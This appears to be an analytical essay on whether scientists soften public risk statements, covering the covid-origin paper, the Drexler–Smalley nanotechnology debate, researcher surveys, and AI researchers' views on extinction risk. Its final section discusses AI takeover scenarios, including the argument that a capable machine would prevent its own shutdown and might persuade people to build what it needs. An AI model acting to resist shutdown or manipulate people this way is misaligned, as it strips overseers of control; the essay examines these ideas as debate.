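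On February 16, 2020, Shan-Lu Liu, lead author of a commentary that appeared in *Emerging Microbes & Infections* that month, wrote privately that "we cannot rule out the possibility" of a leak. He therefore proposed replacing the working title, which said there was no evidence of a laboratory origin, with one about engineering alone, and the published title makes only that narrower claim. Andersen and his co-authors had the same doubt and could have limited their claim in the same way. Liu's group was not fully open, however, because it used some comments from Zhengli Shi of the Wuhan institute and Baric, who had both reviewed the manuscript, without acknowledging either of them.

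### The authors' answers and the demands for retraction

When the February 2020 messages became public in 2023, Andersen said they showed only "Scientists doing science and having private conversations", according to Public, a news site that had accused him of running a propaganda exercise. In written testimony he called the claim that Fauci had orchestrated the paper to cover up a laboratory origin "absurd and false". Garry told the hearing that the wildlife trade remained the most likely source. The subcommittee's Democrats reported that Fauci and Collins had not suppressed the lab-leak theory.

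Andersen is right that scientists need somewhere to think aloud. Public counted nearly 60 statements from January 31 to February 28, 2020, as expressions of belief in a leak or in engineering, but the same men often argued both sides within a few hours. At one point Andersen asked, "Destroy the world based on sequence data. Yay or nay?" It would be a mistake to read every line of such a conversation as a considered opinion. The odds Andersen and Holmes gave in June 2020 are harder to dismiss as thinking aloud, because they settled on them after a long discussion and a call. Neither the Senate committee's announcement of the 2026 release nor Pielke's article includes a reply from the authors.

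On July 26, 2023, Biosafety Now, a campaign group of scientists, asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the paper (*"Proximal Origins" Retraction Request #1*, 2023). The group argued that the paper had played the central role in persuading the public that science had established a natural origin. A petition gathered over 1,300 signatures within days, according to The Disinformation Chronicle's *Scientists Call for Nature Medicine to Retract Paper Denying Wuhan Lab Accident*. The journal declined, saying that neither authors' private remarks nor disagreement with their stated views was in itself grounds for retraction.

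Journals usually retract papers because the data are false or the analysis is badly wrong. The genomes that Andersen and his colleagues analysed were real, and other scientists could examine them and reach their own conclusions. But readers couldn't check the sentence beginning "we do not believe", because it reports a state of mind. If Andersen did believe it in March 2020, a note that summer saying the authors had become less sure would have served readers better than a retraction. A note would be harder to publish now. The Disinformation Chronicle revealed that the Trump administration has also written to the journal, and many readers would see any change to the paper as a concession to the government.

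## Public statements against anonymous answers: nanotechnology

Few scientists have had their private messages published, as Andersen and his colleagues have, so an anonymous survey is often the best available evidence of what researchers in other fields believe. If scientists soften their public risk statements, they should sound more worried when they answer anonymously. Social scientists surveyed nanotechnology researchers several times between 2007 and 2011, soon after some of the best-known people in the field had argued in public about its dangers.

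### Grey goo

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, popularized the word "nanotechnology" with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He used it for machines he called molecular assemblers, which would build objects by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right positions. He expected assemblers to make almost anything without pollution. They might also make other assemblers, and Drexler warned that these machines could escape control and break down living matter to copy themselves. This became known as the "grey goo" scenario.

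The scenario is frightening because doubling adds up quickly. If a machine weighing a quadrillionth of a gram and all its descendants each made one copy an hour, 110 doublings would produce about a trillion tonnes of machines, roughly the mass of all life on Earth, in less than five days. Real machines would run short of energy and raw materials well before then. The danger therefore depends on whether anyone could build a machine that copies itself from whatever it finds outdoors.

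Few people outside the field paid much attention until April 2000, when Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a swarm of such machines, followed in 2002. The following March, Phillips (2003) asked in *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers* whether scare stories would stifle nanotechnology at birth.

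### Smalley's dispute with Drexler

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University in Texas, thought assemblers were impossible. He had won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules. He had also spent about a decade promoting a national research programme in nanotechnology, so public fear of the field could have undone that work.

In *Scientific American* in September 2001, Smalley raised two objections to assemblers, which he called the fat fingers and sticky fingers problems. An assembler would have to control many atoms at once in a very small space, but its fingers would also be made of atoms and would not all fit. The atoms it was moving would also tend to stick to the fingers. Smalley wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers", and the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, quoted the line.

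Drexler answered in an open letter in April 2003. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed it that December with three further letters and an introduction by Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Most of the correspondence is about chemistry. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed picking up single atoms. His machines would bring whole molecules together, and the atoms in them would stay bonded to their neighbours without fingers, as they do when an enzyme or a ribosome builds something in a cell.

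Smalley accepted that enzymes can do precise chemistry, but said that the known ones work in water, so a machine that relied on them could not make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning arms would press molecules together in a dry environment, and holding them apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a step gave the wrong product, engineers could change the conditions or choose something else to make. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together usually gives a reaction other than the one you want. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very short list of reactions would work.

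Smalley also believed, according to Baum, that speculation about the dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. Drexler quoted him as calling the scenario a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" that should not be allowed to scare people away from the field. Drexler accused Smalley of trying "to calm the public through false claims of impossibility", and predicted that this would fail and expose other scientists to a backlash. But Drexler's warnings also served a research programme, since he argued that the United States and its allies had to pursue the technology vigorously because enemies could abuse it, and that not doing so would amount to unilateral disarmament.

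Smalley ended his last letter to Drexler by describing a recent talk to about 700 pupils near Houston, who had been asked to write essays on "Why I Am a Nanogeek". In nearly half of the 30 best essays, pupils assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of those pupils were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. He asked other chemists to help him show children that there would be "no such monster", although he acknowledged that the future held real risks.

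An essay in The New Atlantis sympathetic to Drexler complained that Smalley had abandoned scientific reasoning for an emotional appeal. That fairly describes his final paragraphs but not the letters as a whole, since he had made a serious chemical objection that Drexler did not fully answer.

Smalley's case looks more like motivated belief than softening, if it is either. He said openly that he wanted to protect public support, and he is not known to have admitted privately that assemblers might work. His conclusion did go further than his argument. He had shown that nobody had described the necessary chemistry in convincing detail, which is a good reason to doubt that assemblers were coming soon but doesn't prove that they will never exist. He even told Drexler that by failing to supply a working strategy, Drexler had "implicitly" agreed that the idea could not work. Drexler had built his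 career on assemblers, so he had an interest in the opposite conclusion. Neither man mentioned a law in these letters. Smalley was afraid of losing public goodwill, and with it the money for research.

### Drexler backs away from grey goo

In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines. They argued that a desktop factory controlled by an outside computer could do the work. It would be simpler and more efficient than a free-roaming replicator, so nobody would have a reason to do the hard engineering a replicator would require. In a newspaper article that month, *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called the grey goo scenario an "obsolete distraction" and wished he had given it a less catchy name.

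Drexler told the BBC that grey goo was "well within the realm of physical law", according to Rincon (2004), *Nanotech guru turns back on 'goo'*. He had changed the question from whether such a machine could exist to whether anyone would want to build one. The press office that announced the paper blurred this difference with the headline "Nanotechnology Pioneer Slays Grey Goo Myths", and an Australian newspaper reported him as saying that there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology.

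No new experiment prompted the change. Drexler wrote that researchers had begun to drop small self-replicating systems from their designs more than ten years earlier, so he could have made the same correction in the 1990s. By 2004 he also had good reason to want people to forget about grey goo, because it made his proposals easy to ridicule just when he was asking for an independent scientific review of them. But in the same article he warned that people might deliberately use molecular manufacturing in economic and military competition, and he gave BBC readers a similar warning about new weapons. He would have left these warnings out if he had only wanted to reassure the public.

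Drexler also made the most direct accusation of softening in this field. He wrote that scientists' efforts to separate their work from grey goo had led to "false scientific denials" of his original ideas. Many scientists did dismiss his tiny robots as too absurd to consider, according to Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*. But Drexler's article gave no evidence that these scientists privately took the danger more seriously.

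### Afraid of the public's fear

Arie Rip, who studies science and technology at the University of Twente, looked at what nanotechnologists expected from the public. In *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006), he used "folk theory" to mean a generalisation that a group shares and acts on without testing it properly. The physicist Richard Jones summarises Rip's examples in *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, a post on the blog Soft Machines.

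One folk theory was that the public greets every new technology with a "wow" and later turns against it with a "yuck", as it had supposedly done with genetically modified crops. Rip doubted that this had happened with the crops, or that the public was so fickle. He also thought nanotechnologists imagined far more public fear than surveys had measured. Many insiders expected a film of *Prey* to set off a major backlash. Rip called this fear of other people's fear "nanophobia-phobia".

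If Rip was right, nanoscientists had a motive to sound calm even when the public was already calm and no legislature was threatening to regulate them. A chemist who expects the public to panic may leave a real uncertainty out of an interview. But Rip described what nanotechnologists expected and did not measure whether those expectations changed what they said.

### What nanoscientists answered in private

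The best-known survey took place in May and June 2007. A team led by Dietram Scheufele of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Elizabeth Corley of Arizona State University mailed a questionnaire to 1,022 scientists in the United States who had written frequently cited papers on nanotechnology. Of these, 363 replied, a response rate of 39.5% after adjusting for people who could not be reached or did not qualify. The team compared their answers with those from a telephone survey of American households.

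Arizona State University's *Nanotech's impacts worry scientists* reports that more than 30% of the scientists were concerned about risks to human health, compared with 20% of the public. New forms of pollution concerned 20% of the scientists and 15% of the public, but this difference is not very reliable because the scientists' figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The public worried more than the scientists about losing privacy and jobs. Experts had worried less than the public about nuclear power and genetically modified food, so it was unusual for them to worry more about any hazard of a new technology.

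These figures don't show that scientists were hiding their concern. According to Scheufele, scientists were saying "we don't know" because nobody had done the research. ETC Group's *Nanotech News in Living Colour* (2004), a newsletter from a campaign group that wanted much tighter controls, acknowledged three years before the survey that people in Europe and North America were already openly discussing the health and environmental risks. Scheufele also thought scientists treated communication as an afterthought, and his team noted that the news media had paid little attention to nanotechnology. The public may have been less worried mainly because it had heard less about nanotechnology.

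The answers on grey goo are a more direct test, because many scientists had publicly denied that danger. According to NNI, one in twenty scientists considered nanobots a risk, half the share among the public. If many scientists had been dismissing grey goo in public while worrying about it in private, the figure should have been higher. But the survey came three years after Drexler had backed away from the scenario, so we can't infer from it what scientists believed when Smalley was arguing with him.

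In 2009 Corley, Scheufele and a colleague, Qian Hu, used the same 363 replies to study what made nanoscientists support regulation. The survey had asked how strongly they agreed that academic and commercial nanotechnology research should be regulated, and the researchers combined the two answers into a score. Scientists who saw greater risks supported more regulation, while seeing greater benefits made no clear difference overall. Economically conservative scientists supported less regulation, as University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists and public differ on views about nanotechnology regulation* (2009) also reports. The respondents, few of whom worked in industry, were slightly more willing to regulate commercial research than academic research. This resembles Berg's remark that everyone at Asilomar wanted to draw a circle around their own work, but commercial research is also closer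 to products that people buy.

In other surveys, too, researchers were worried about some hazards and open to rules. Besley, Kramer and Priest (2008), in *Opinion on Nanotechnology*, surveyed 177 American nanotechnology researchers. On average, respondents saw the greatest risks in public health and the environment, and thought regulation in these areas was most needed and least adequate.

Corley, Kim and Scheufele (2015), in *Scientists’ Ethical Obligations and Social Responsibility for Nanotechnology Research*, analysed a 2011 postal survey of 444 leading American nanoscientists. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. "Nanotechnology is risky for society" averaged 2.42 and "Nanotechnology is useful for society" averaged 4.77. Yet respondents also tended to agree (average 4.07) that funding agencies should require laboratories to adopt guidelines protecting workers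 from nanomaterials, a requirement that would have applied to many of their own laboratories. They were much less willing to accept responsibility for what other people did with their discoveries (average 1.85).

### Developers, toxicologists and regulators

Surveys of "nanoscientists" mostly reach people who make new materials. In 20 interviews published in 2007, Maria Powell compared some of these developers with scientists who study the materials' effects on health and the environment. The two groups disagreed about how new and how serious the risks were. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common this disagreement is, and the interviewees were not anonymous to the interviewer.

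Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues (2014), in *Scientists versus Regulators*, tested the difference on a larger scale. Between June and November 2010, they invited 2,100 experts in the United States and Canada to take an online survey. The overall response rate was 23%, and they analysed 404 replies. One question was whether the benefits of nanotechnology would outweigh its risks.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Benefits outweigh risks, somewhat or greatly | Benefits greatly outweigh risks | Don't know |
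|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of nanomaterials | 180 | 16% | 81% | 61% | 11% |
| Toxicologists and other health and safety scientists | 121 | 33% | 66% | 44% | 16% |
| Scientists and officials in government agencies | 103 | 32% | 58% | 28% | 23% |

The experts also rated the risk of 14 uses and situations, such as nanomaterials in cosmetics, in fuel additives and in the workplace. Developers gave each one the lowest average rating of any group, and regulators tended to give the highest. But the groups broadly agreed on how to rank the uses by risk, and all of them put computer chips at the bottom. An official deciding what to inspect first could therefore have asked any of the groups. Similarly, a buyer in the economists' model can trust a seller about which of two goods is better.

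Beaudrie and colleagues found that the differences between the groups faded when they adjusted for gender, discipline and employer, and that people's attitudes explained much more. They concluded that attitudes mattered, not the group as such. However, the adjustment is hard to interpret because about 97% of the regulators worked for a government, so adjusting for employer removes most of what distinguishes them from everyone else. Attitudes to regulation are hard to interpret for a similar reason. If developers dislike precautionary rules because the rules would slow their work, that attitude may be how their interests affect their view of the risk.

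Another comparison from the same survey suggests motivated belief more strongly. Beaudrie and colleagues also asked all three groups to rate ten other hazards, including pesticides, nuclear power and vaccines, and the groups hardly differed. But relative to their ratings of the other hazards, developers placed nanotechnology lower and regulators placed it higher. So developers were unusually relaxed only about the technology they worked on. They also agreed more strongly that nanomaterials offered new benefits than that they posed new risks (averages of 3.50 and 2.89 on a scale of 1 to 4).

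Developers may know more about their materials, or people who expect a technology to be safe may be more likely to work on it. Regulators have biases too, because an agency that underestimates a hazard can expect blame, and one that finds a new hazard can ask for a larger budget. The survey can show that the groups disagree, but not which is closer to the truth.

Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues (2013), in *Expert Views on Regulatory Preparedness for Managing the Risks of Nanotechnologies*, used the 254 replies from people who said they lived in the United States. They asked respondents whether government agencies were adequately prepared to control the risks in each of the 14 situations. In ten of them, all three groups disagreed, on average, that the agencies were prepared. Regulators, who were judging their own agencies, were the most critical. Developers thought the agencies were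 prepared for computers and electronics, the only case in which any group agreed.

In their anonymous answers, the developers mostly did not say that existing controls were good enough, although scientists trying to keep regulators away would have had a reason to say so. In the larger sample of Americans and Canadians, all three groups also leaned towards precaution, developers least, on a set of questions that included stricter toxicity testing and limits on commercial development until researchers knew how to control the risks.

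### What anonymous answers can't show

These surveys measured what people were willing to write on a confidential form. None of the research teams collected what the same people had said at hearings or in newspapers, so they could not have found a gap between any individual's private answers and public statements. Any difference between Smalley's public statements and the answers of 363 other scientists could be a selection effect, because they come from different people.

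Anonymity also removes only some of the reasons to soften. It protects respondents from angry colleagues and hostile reporters. But scientists who want to protect nanotechnology from new laws know that the researchers will publish the totals and that officials may read them. They have much the same reason to tick "low risk" on the form as to say it publicly. A survey that finds no hidden worry therefore can't rule out softening, and it is no better than private letters at revealing motivated belief.

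Low response rates add to the uncertainty. The 2007 survey had a response rate of 39.5%. If 30% of respondents were worried about health, the share among all the scientists sampled could be as low as 12%, if no non-respondents were worried, or as high as 72%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but a moderate difference between respondents and non-respondents could easily cancel out the gap between scientists and the public. Surveys of AI researchers have the same weaknesses.

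The link between scientists' politics and their support for regulation is the result most easily misread as evidence that they soften their risk statements. Two chemists who both say that a material has a 1 in 100 chance of harming workers may disagree about a law because one distrusts government, even though neither has softened the risk. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's announcement, Scheufele warned policymakers that when they ask scientists about inconclusive findings, they get "both their professional judgment and their personal views". Policymakers therefore have good reason to ask for the two separately.

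### A study that would settle it

A better study would randomly assign scientists to answer the same question under one of three conditions. One group would estimate a particular risk in confidence. A second would do so for publication under their own names, at a time when no law on that hazard was expected. A third would also answer under their own names, but their estimates would go to a legislative committee drafting a bill on it. Since the same hazard can't both have and lack a pending bill, the researchers would probably need two similar materials, with only one covered by the bill, and would ask everyone about both.

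If the named estimates for the uncovered material were lower than the confidential ones, scientists would be softening their statements for some general reason, such as caution or fear of controversy. If the gap between named and confidential estimates were wider for the covered material among people writing to the committee, the prospect of regulation would be the likely cause. The researchers would also have to count refusals, because a worried scientist can also soften by declining to answer under his or her own name.

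Suppose 30% of scientists call a risk serious in confidence and 20% do so in public. The researchers would need about 290 replies in each group, or 870 for all three, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Beaudrie and colleagues drew their developers from a pool of more than 5,700 authors and got replies from 16% of those they invited. At that rate, inviting the whole pool would bring in about 900 replies, barely enough for the simplest comparison. Detecting a difference between the two materials would take more replies.

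Even the confidential group might understate the risks to protect the field. One way to discourage this is to ask for forecasts that can be checked, such as whether a certain nanotube will cause tumours in a planned two-year rat study, and pay respondents for accuracy, so that playing down the danger would cost them money. Clark and colleagues' survey of psychology professors came closer to this design than the nanotechnology surveys did, but it relied on the professors' own reports of how they would behave.

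### The hazards that turned out to be real

Smalley's dispute with his critics remains unresolved because nobody has built a self-replicating assembler or proved that one will never exist. Ordinary particles have turned out to be the more pressing problem, as toxicologists expected. In 2008 researchers in Britain injected carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice and found that long, straight ones caused asbestos-like inflammation, while short or tangled ones did not. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of long, rigid nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans, based on tumours in rodents. It found too little evidence to classify the others.

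Nanotechnology therefore never had a single level of risk for scientists to overstate or understate. If one chemist said in 2005 that most nanomaterials were harmless and another said that some might behave like asbestos, both could have been right. The scientists who reported concern about health in 2007 were answering a question about the whole field before most of this evidence existed.

Governments have adopted rules for particular materials and uses, in addition to the American and European reporting requirements of 2017 and 2020. In 2022 the European Union banned titanium dioxide, a white colouring that contains some nanoscale particles, from food, because its food safety agency could no longer rule out damage to DNA. In 2013 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommended that workers breathe air with no more than 1 microgram of carbon nanotubes or nanofibres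 per cubic metre, averaged over a working day. That limit is not binding because, as Corley and colleagues note, the institute does not issue regulations. They suggest that where formal rules are missing, workers may depend on their supervisors' sense of duty. Nearly all the nanoscientists they surveyed agreed that laboratory directors are obliged to protect their staff from unhealthy exposure.

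## AI researchers: dismissing a hazard, and holding back a warning

Smalley and Drexler argued about a machine that nobody had built, and AI researchers have had a similar argument about loss of control, the possibility that people will build a system more capable than themselves and then be unable to stop or correct it. Some accuse their colleagues of dismissing this danger for years to protect the field. Others think the danger is grave but have understated it.

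### The charge of denial

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the field's main textbook, so his colleagues could not easily call him an outsider. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), he complained that AI researchers had responded to the problem of superintelligent AI mostly with "various forms of denial". Some had told him that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. Many had said that people could always switch a dangerous machine off. Russell replied that a sufficiently intelligent machine would expect this and prevent it, because it could not achieve any objective once it was off.

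He suspected that the denial came mainly from "tribalism", an instinct to defend AI against what sounded like an attack. His evidence is mostly that the arguments were poor. But people also give poor arguments for things they sincerely believe, especially when they haven't thought about a subject for long.

*Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023) gives an account close to that second explanation. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher with ten years in the field, had assumed that his colleagues must have good reasons not to worry about extinction. He came to think the reasons were "cultural and historical". After several waves of hype came to nothing, most researchers stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and turned to narrow tasks such as driving. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers dismissed it as science fiction, often without knowing the arguments.

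In a later memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger adds a more self-interested motive. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the best-known pioneers of deep learning, all played down the risk in the years after 2012, when their long-neglected approach had begun to work. He writes that considering whether this might be bad news would have "rained on their parade". He also recalls telling strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, and they would say that was cool and name their own research topic. People who were anxious to protect their field would probably have argued with him, so this sounds more like indifference.

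The field did have funding and recruitment to protect. In 1973 a British government review, the Lighthill report, criticised AI's unmet promises, and the country's Science Research Council cut the field's funding. Another slump followed in the late 1980s. Researchers who had lived through either had reason to avoid grand predictions of any kind, including frightening ones. More recently, in a discussion published by AIhub (2023), a site where AI researchers write for the public, the roboticist Sabine Hauert worried that calling AI "an existential threat" would put newcomers off joining the field.

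These motives for playing down a danger concern money, reputation and students, and neither Russell nor Krueger names fear of regulation as the main cause. Two documents that leading researchers wrote for the public, seven years apart, allow a closer look.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. He convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. Its 25 participants, listed in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, included Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni and Thomas Dietterich, who all later became public sceptics. AAAI asked the panel to report on "the myths and potential realities" of public anxieties, and to consider whether researchers needed guidelines. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, which the organisers chose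 partly because the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA was held there.

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the chairs' interim report (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), describes overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about large-scale loss of control. One subgroup suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists were comfortable.

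The chairs gave no probability and little explanation for that comfort beyond the field's slow progress, which they admitted many AI scientists found disappointing. Yet some panelists wanted research to define an intelligence explosion properly and find out how likely one was. The subgroup was therefore proposing to reassure people about a likelihood that these colleagues thought nobody had yet worked out.

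At least one participant, David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup, was less comfortable than the report suggested. He told a correspondent who asked about the passage that many people had supported the wording, but that he personally thought an AI chain reaction in the next few decades "should not be dismissed" and was trying his hardest to bring one about. Similarly, after the Falmouth meeting of 1977, Bruce Levin wrote privately that the participants had not agreed on a point the public took as settled. McAllester didn't misstate his own view in public, but a summary of what a group thinks "overall" leaves out the people who disagree, and a reader can't tell how many there are.

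Regulation is a poor explanation for the panel's calm. No legislature was considering a law on AI research in 2009, and the chairs did not mention one. Their legal subgroup discussed who should pay when an autonomous system causes harm. Bart Selman, the other chair, recalled in a later talk that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". His slides for that talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, report that five years later a good fraction of researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear reliably. This shift suggests that their earlier scepticism was sincere, since they became more worried when the evidence changed, even though they had more funding to lose by then.

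### The AI100 report of 2016

Horvitz's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that the AAAI panel led him to set up a much longer project of the same name at Stanford, known as AI100. AI100's first panel had 17 members, five of whom had also sat on the AAAI panel. A few of the 17 worked for companies, including Microsoft and X, a sister company of Google.

By the time they wrote, the public argument had become much louder. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had warned about AI in 2014, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published a widely read book on superintelligence. A Washington think tank had called such warnings "Luddite-induced paranoia", to which Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, replied that many of the people who gave them were leading AI researchers. The panel published AI100's *Artificial Intelligence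 and Life in 2030* (2016) that September. The two panels compare as follows:

| | AAAI panel, 2009 | AI100 panel, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Sceptical overall, but more research needed on how likely it is | No imminent threat; a race of superhuman robots is probably not even possible |
| Regulation | No position on a law; discussed liability for harm | Regulating "AI" in general would be misguided; particular industries will need their own rules |
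| Public fear | Outsiders dwell on radical outcomes, and scientists should explain why these are unlikely | Fear could slow AI or drive it underground, and scare-mongering could fuel opposition |

The most disputed sentence in the 2016 report includes the words "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell pointed out that the panel offered no argument for it. In gotcha!'s *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe*, he agreed that there was no imminent threat but not that there was no long-term one. Etzioni, a member of the panel, said in the same article that "the fearmongering is not based on any data". That is true, but nobody can have data on losing control of a machine that doesn't exist yet, so the lack of data doesn't support reassurance either.

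In an anonymous survey the same year, Katja Grace and several colleagues questioned 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Their combined answers gave an even chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. The AI100 panel's judgment of "probably" not "even possible" was thus far from the typical view in the field. But when respondents were asked the nearly identical question of when machines would be able to take over all occupations, they gave a date more than a century away. The panel had also written about robots, not software, and mainly aimed to describe a North American city in 2030.

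No member is known to have privately disagreed with that sentence, and seventeen people who doubted the alarming stories could have written it sincerely. The difference is therefore more likely due to how members were selected than to members softening their views.

The panel's passages on regulation give more reason to suspect that it softened its statements. The members expected pressure for tougher rules. They thought that misunderstanding, "especially against a background of scare-mongering", could turn people against technologies that would benefit everyone, which they called a "tragic mistake". Anyone who believes that has a motive to sound reassuring, and few documents from AI researchers come so close to stating such a motive.

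But they also opposed a general law because AI has no clear definition, and because a self-driving car poses different dangers from a program that helps a judge decide on parole. They praised a regulatory approach that combined "tough transparency requirements and meaningful enforcement". They recommended that governments hire their own experts, because untrained officials "may simply take the word of industry technologists" and approve something dangerous. A panel that wanted officials to rely on its reassurances would be unlikely to advise them to depend less on people like its own members.

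Part of the reassurance turned out to be wrong. In 2016 the panel wrote that each application of AI needed years of specialised research. By 2023 even sceptics were describing models that developers train once and quickly adapt to many tasks. But many researchers shared the panel's wrong forecast, so the error is weak evidence of what the panel believed.

### The sceptics' reasons

Four of those sceptics (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues) set out one of the fullest cases against the extinction argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They were responding to a May 2023 statement in which many prominent researchers called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They accept that superintelligence might be possible and could in principle kill everyone, but they ask how it would do so.

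They argue that species have wiped out others by competing for the same resources, hunting them or altering their environment, and that AI can't do any of these by itself. People mine its metals, make its chips, build its power stations and lay its cables. A superintelligent system would know that it depended on them and would have reason to keep them alive. It could do without people only if machines ran the whole chain from mine to data centre. Building such an economy would take a long time, and robots have improved much more slowly than software. Each step would be a "checkpoint" at which people could see the danger growing and act. Governments would likewise have to choose to put weapons of mass destruction under AI control. Until then, a campaign about extinction would take attention away from surveillance, disinformation and other harms that are already happening.

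This argument's strength is that it replaces a vague fear with a list of things that would have to happen first. Its weakest point is the assumption that people would stop at a checkpoint. Krueger had argued in April 2023 that many people would deploy a system with a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and a 1% chance of killing everyone. With about 8 billion people alive, that 1% risk means an expected 80 million deaths, but the owner would get the money and everyone else would share the risk. A system might also persuade people to build what it needed. Richards and colleagues acknowledge this and answer that the best defence is to work on the manipulation and scams that AI already makes possible.

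Researchers also disagree about what such a machine would want. LeCun has often argued that AI will have no instinct for self-preservation unless engineers build one in. Russell replies that self-preservation follows from almost any goal, since a machine that has been switched off can't achieve it. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who sat on the AI100 panel, thought that a program clever enough to subvert human society would also understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell replies that a machine can understand that people object without having any reason to care. These are serious disagreements, and a person could honestly take either side.

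Andrew Ng once compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In a letter to readers in June 2023, *Existential Risk?*, he listed bias, job losses and the concentration of power as real risks, but wrote of AI in general, "I don’t understand how it can lead to human extinction." He thought each new technology had set off a predictable panic, and cited Chris Manning, a Stanford computer scientist, on the "large, quiet majority" of AI researchers who don't share the fear. He also said he respected many of the people who were worried, and promised to talk to some of them in case he had missed something.

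### Telling doubt from softening

There is no known private message in which Ng, LeCun or another leading sceptic admits to fearing what he dismisses in public. The evidence on AI researchers is therefore less direct than the evidence on the virologists who wrote about the origin of covid, whose private messages are known.

Some people with no AI research to protect hold the same doubts. Russell's list of deniers includes Steven Pinker, a psychologist, and Kevin Kelly, a magazine editor, who would lose little if a government restricted machine learning. Even if their arguments are bad, their example makes it more plausible that AI researchers who say the same things believe them too.

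The dangers a sceptic admits are also a clue to motive, since someone who mainly wanted to avoid regulation would play down every hazard that might lead to a law. Emily Bender, a linguist whom Ng cites, dismisses talk of extinction as a distraction from discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers, all of which governments could regulate now. Richards and three colleagues want action on similar harms, but one of the four is a vice president at Google, and they oppose the measures that would burden developers most, such as limits on releasing models openly. They suspect that most AI researchers don't want nuclear-style controls, and take this as a sign that those researchers think extinction is unlikely. This reasoning is weak, because researchers who did expect a catastrophe might still oppose controls that would end their careers, or keep working because they thought others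 would build the technology anyway.

The best test is whether doubters change their minds when their reasons no longer hold. Hinton and Bengio did. Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. That August, Bengio wrote that he had paid too little attention to the risk of losing control of AI, partly because his research results had seemed so far from human abilities. Both had spent their careers on deep learning, so neither gained professionally by calling it dangerous. Their earlier calm may still have been motivated belief, as Krueger suspects, but evidence changed their minds.

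Richards and colleagues' checkpoints let us test other sceptics in the same way. If robots begin to build and supply data centres with little human help, a sincere sceptic should become more worried. A sceptic who finds a new reason for calm each time an old one fails is probably reasoning towards a conclusion they wanted.

### What researchers answer in surveys

The largest survey of AI researchers, also by Grace and her colleagues, covered 2,778 of them in late 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that among the 1,321 who received one version of the question, the median estimate was a 5% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures.

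Grace and her colleagues asked other respondents specifically about a disaster caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%, twice the median for the general question. A consistent person would not rate the narrower risk as more likely, since loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. Different people answered the two versions, but groups this large should not differ so much by chance. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine, so neither figure is a precise measure of what researchers privately believe.

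Dietterich, the AAAI panelist and a former president of the society, was among roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take the survey, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and some asked respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people. About 14% of those invited replied. If many others refused for Dietterich's reason, the survey overstates how worried the field is. The absence of researchers who were too busy or indifferent to answer might have had the same effect.

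Who is surveyed can strongly affect such figures. Before a Harvard event in 2026, the audience answered a question adapted from Grace's, and their mean estimate was 50.5%, three times the AI researchers' figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, but also to changes in the wording and two more years of progress in AI.

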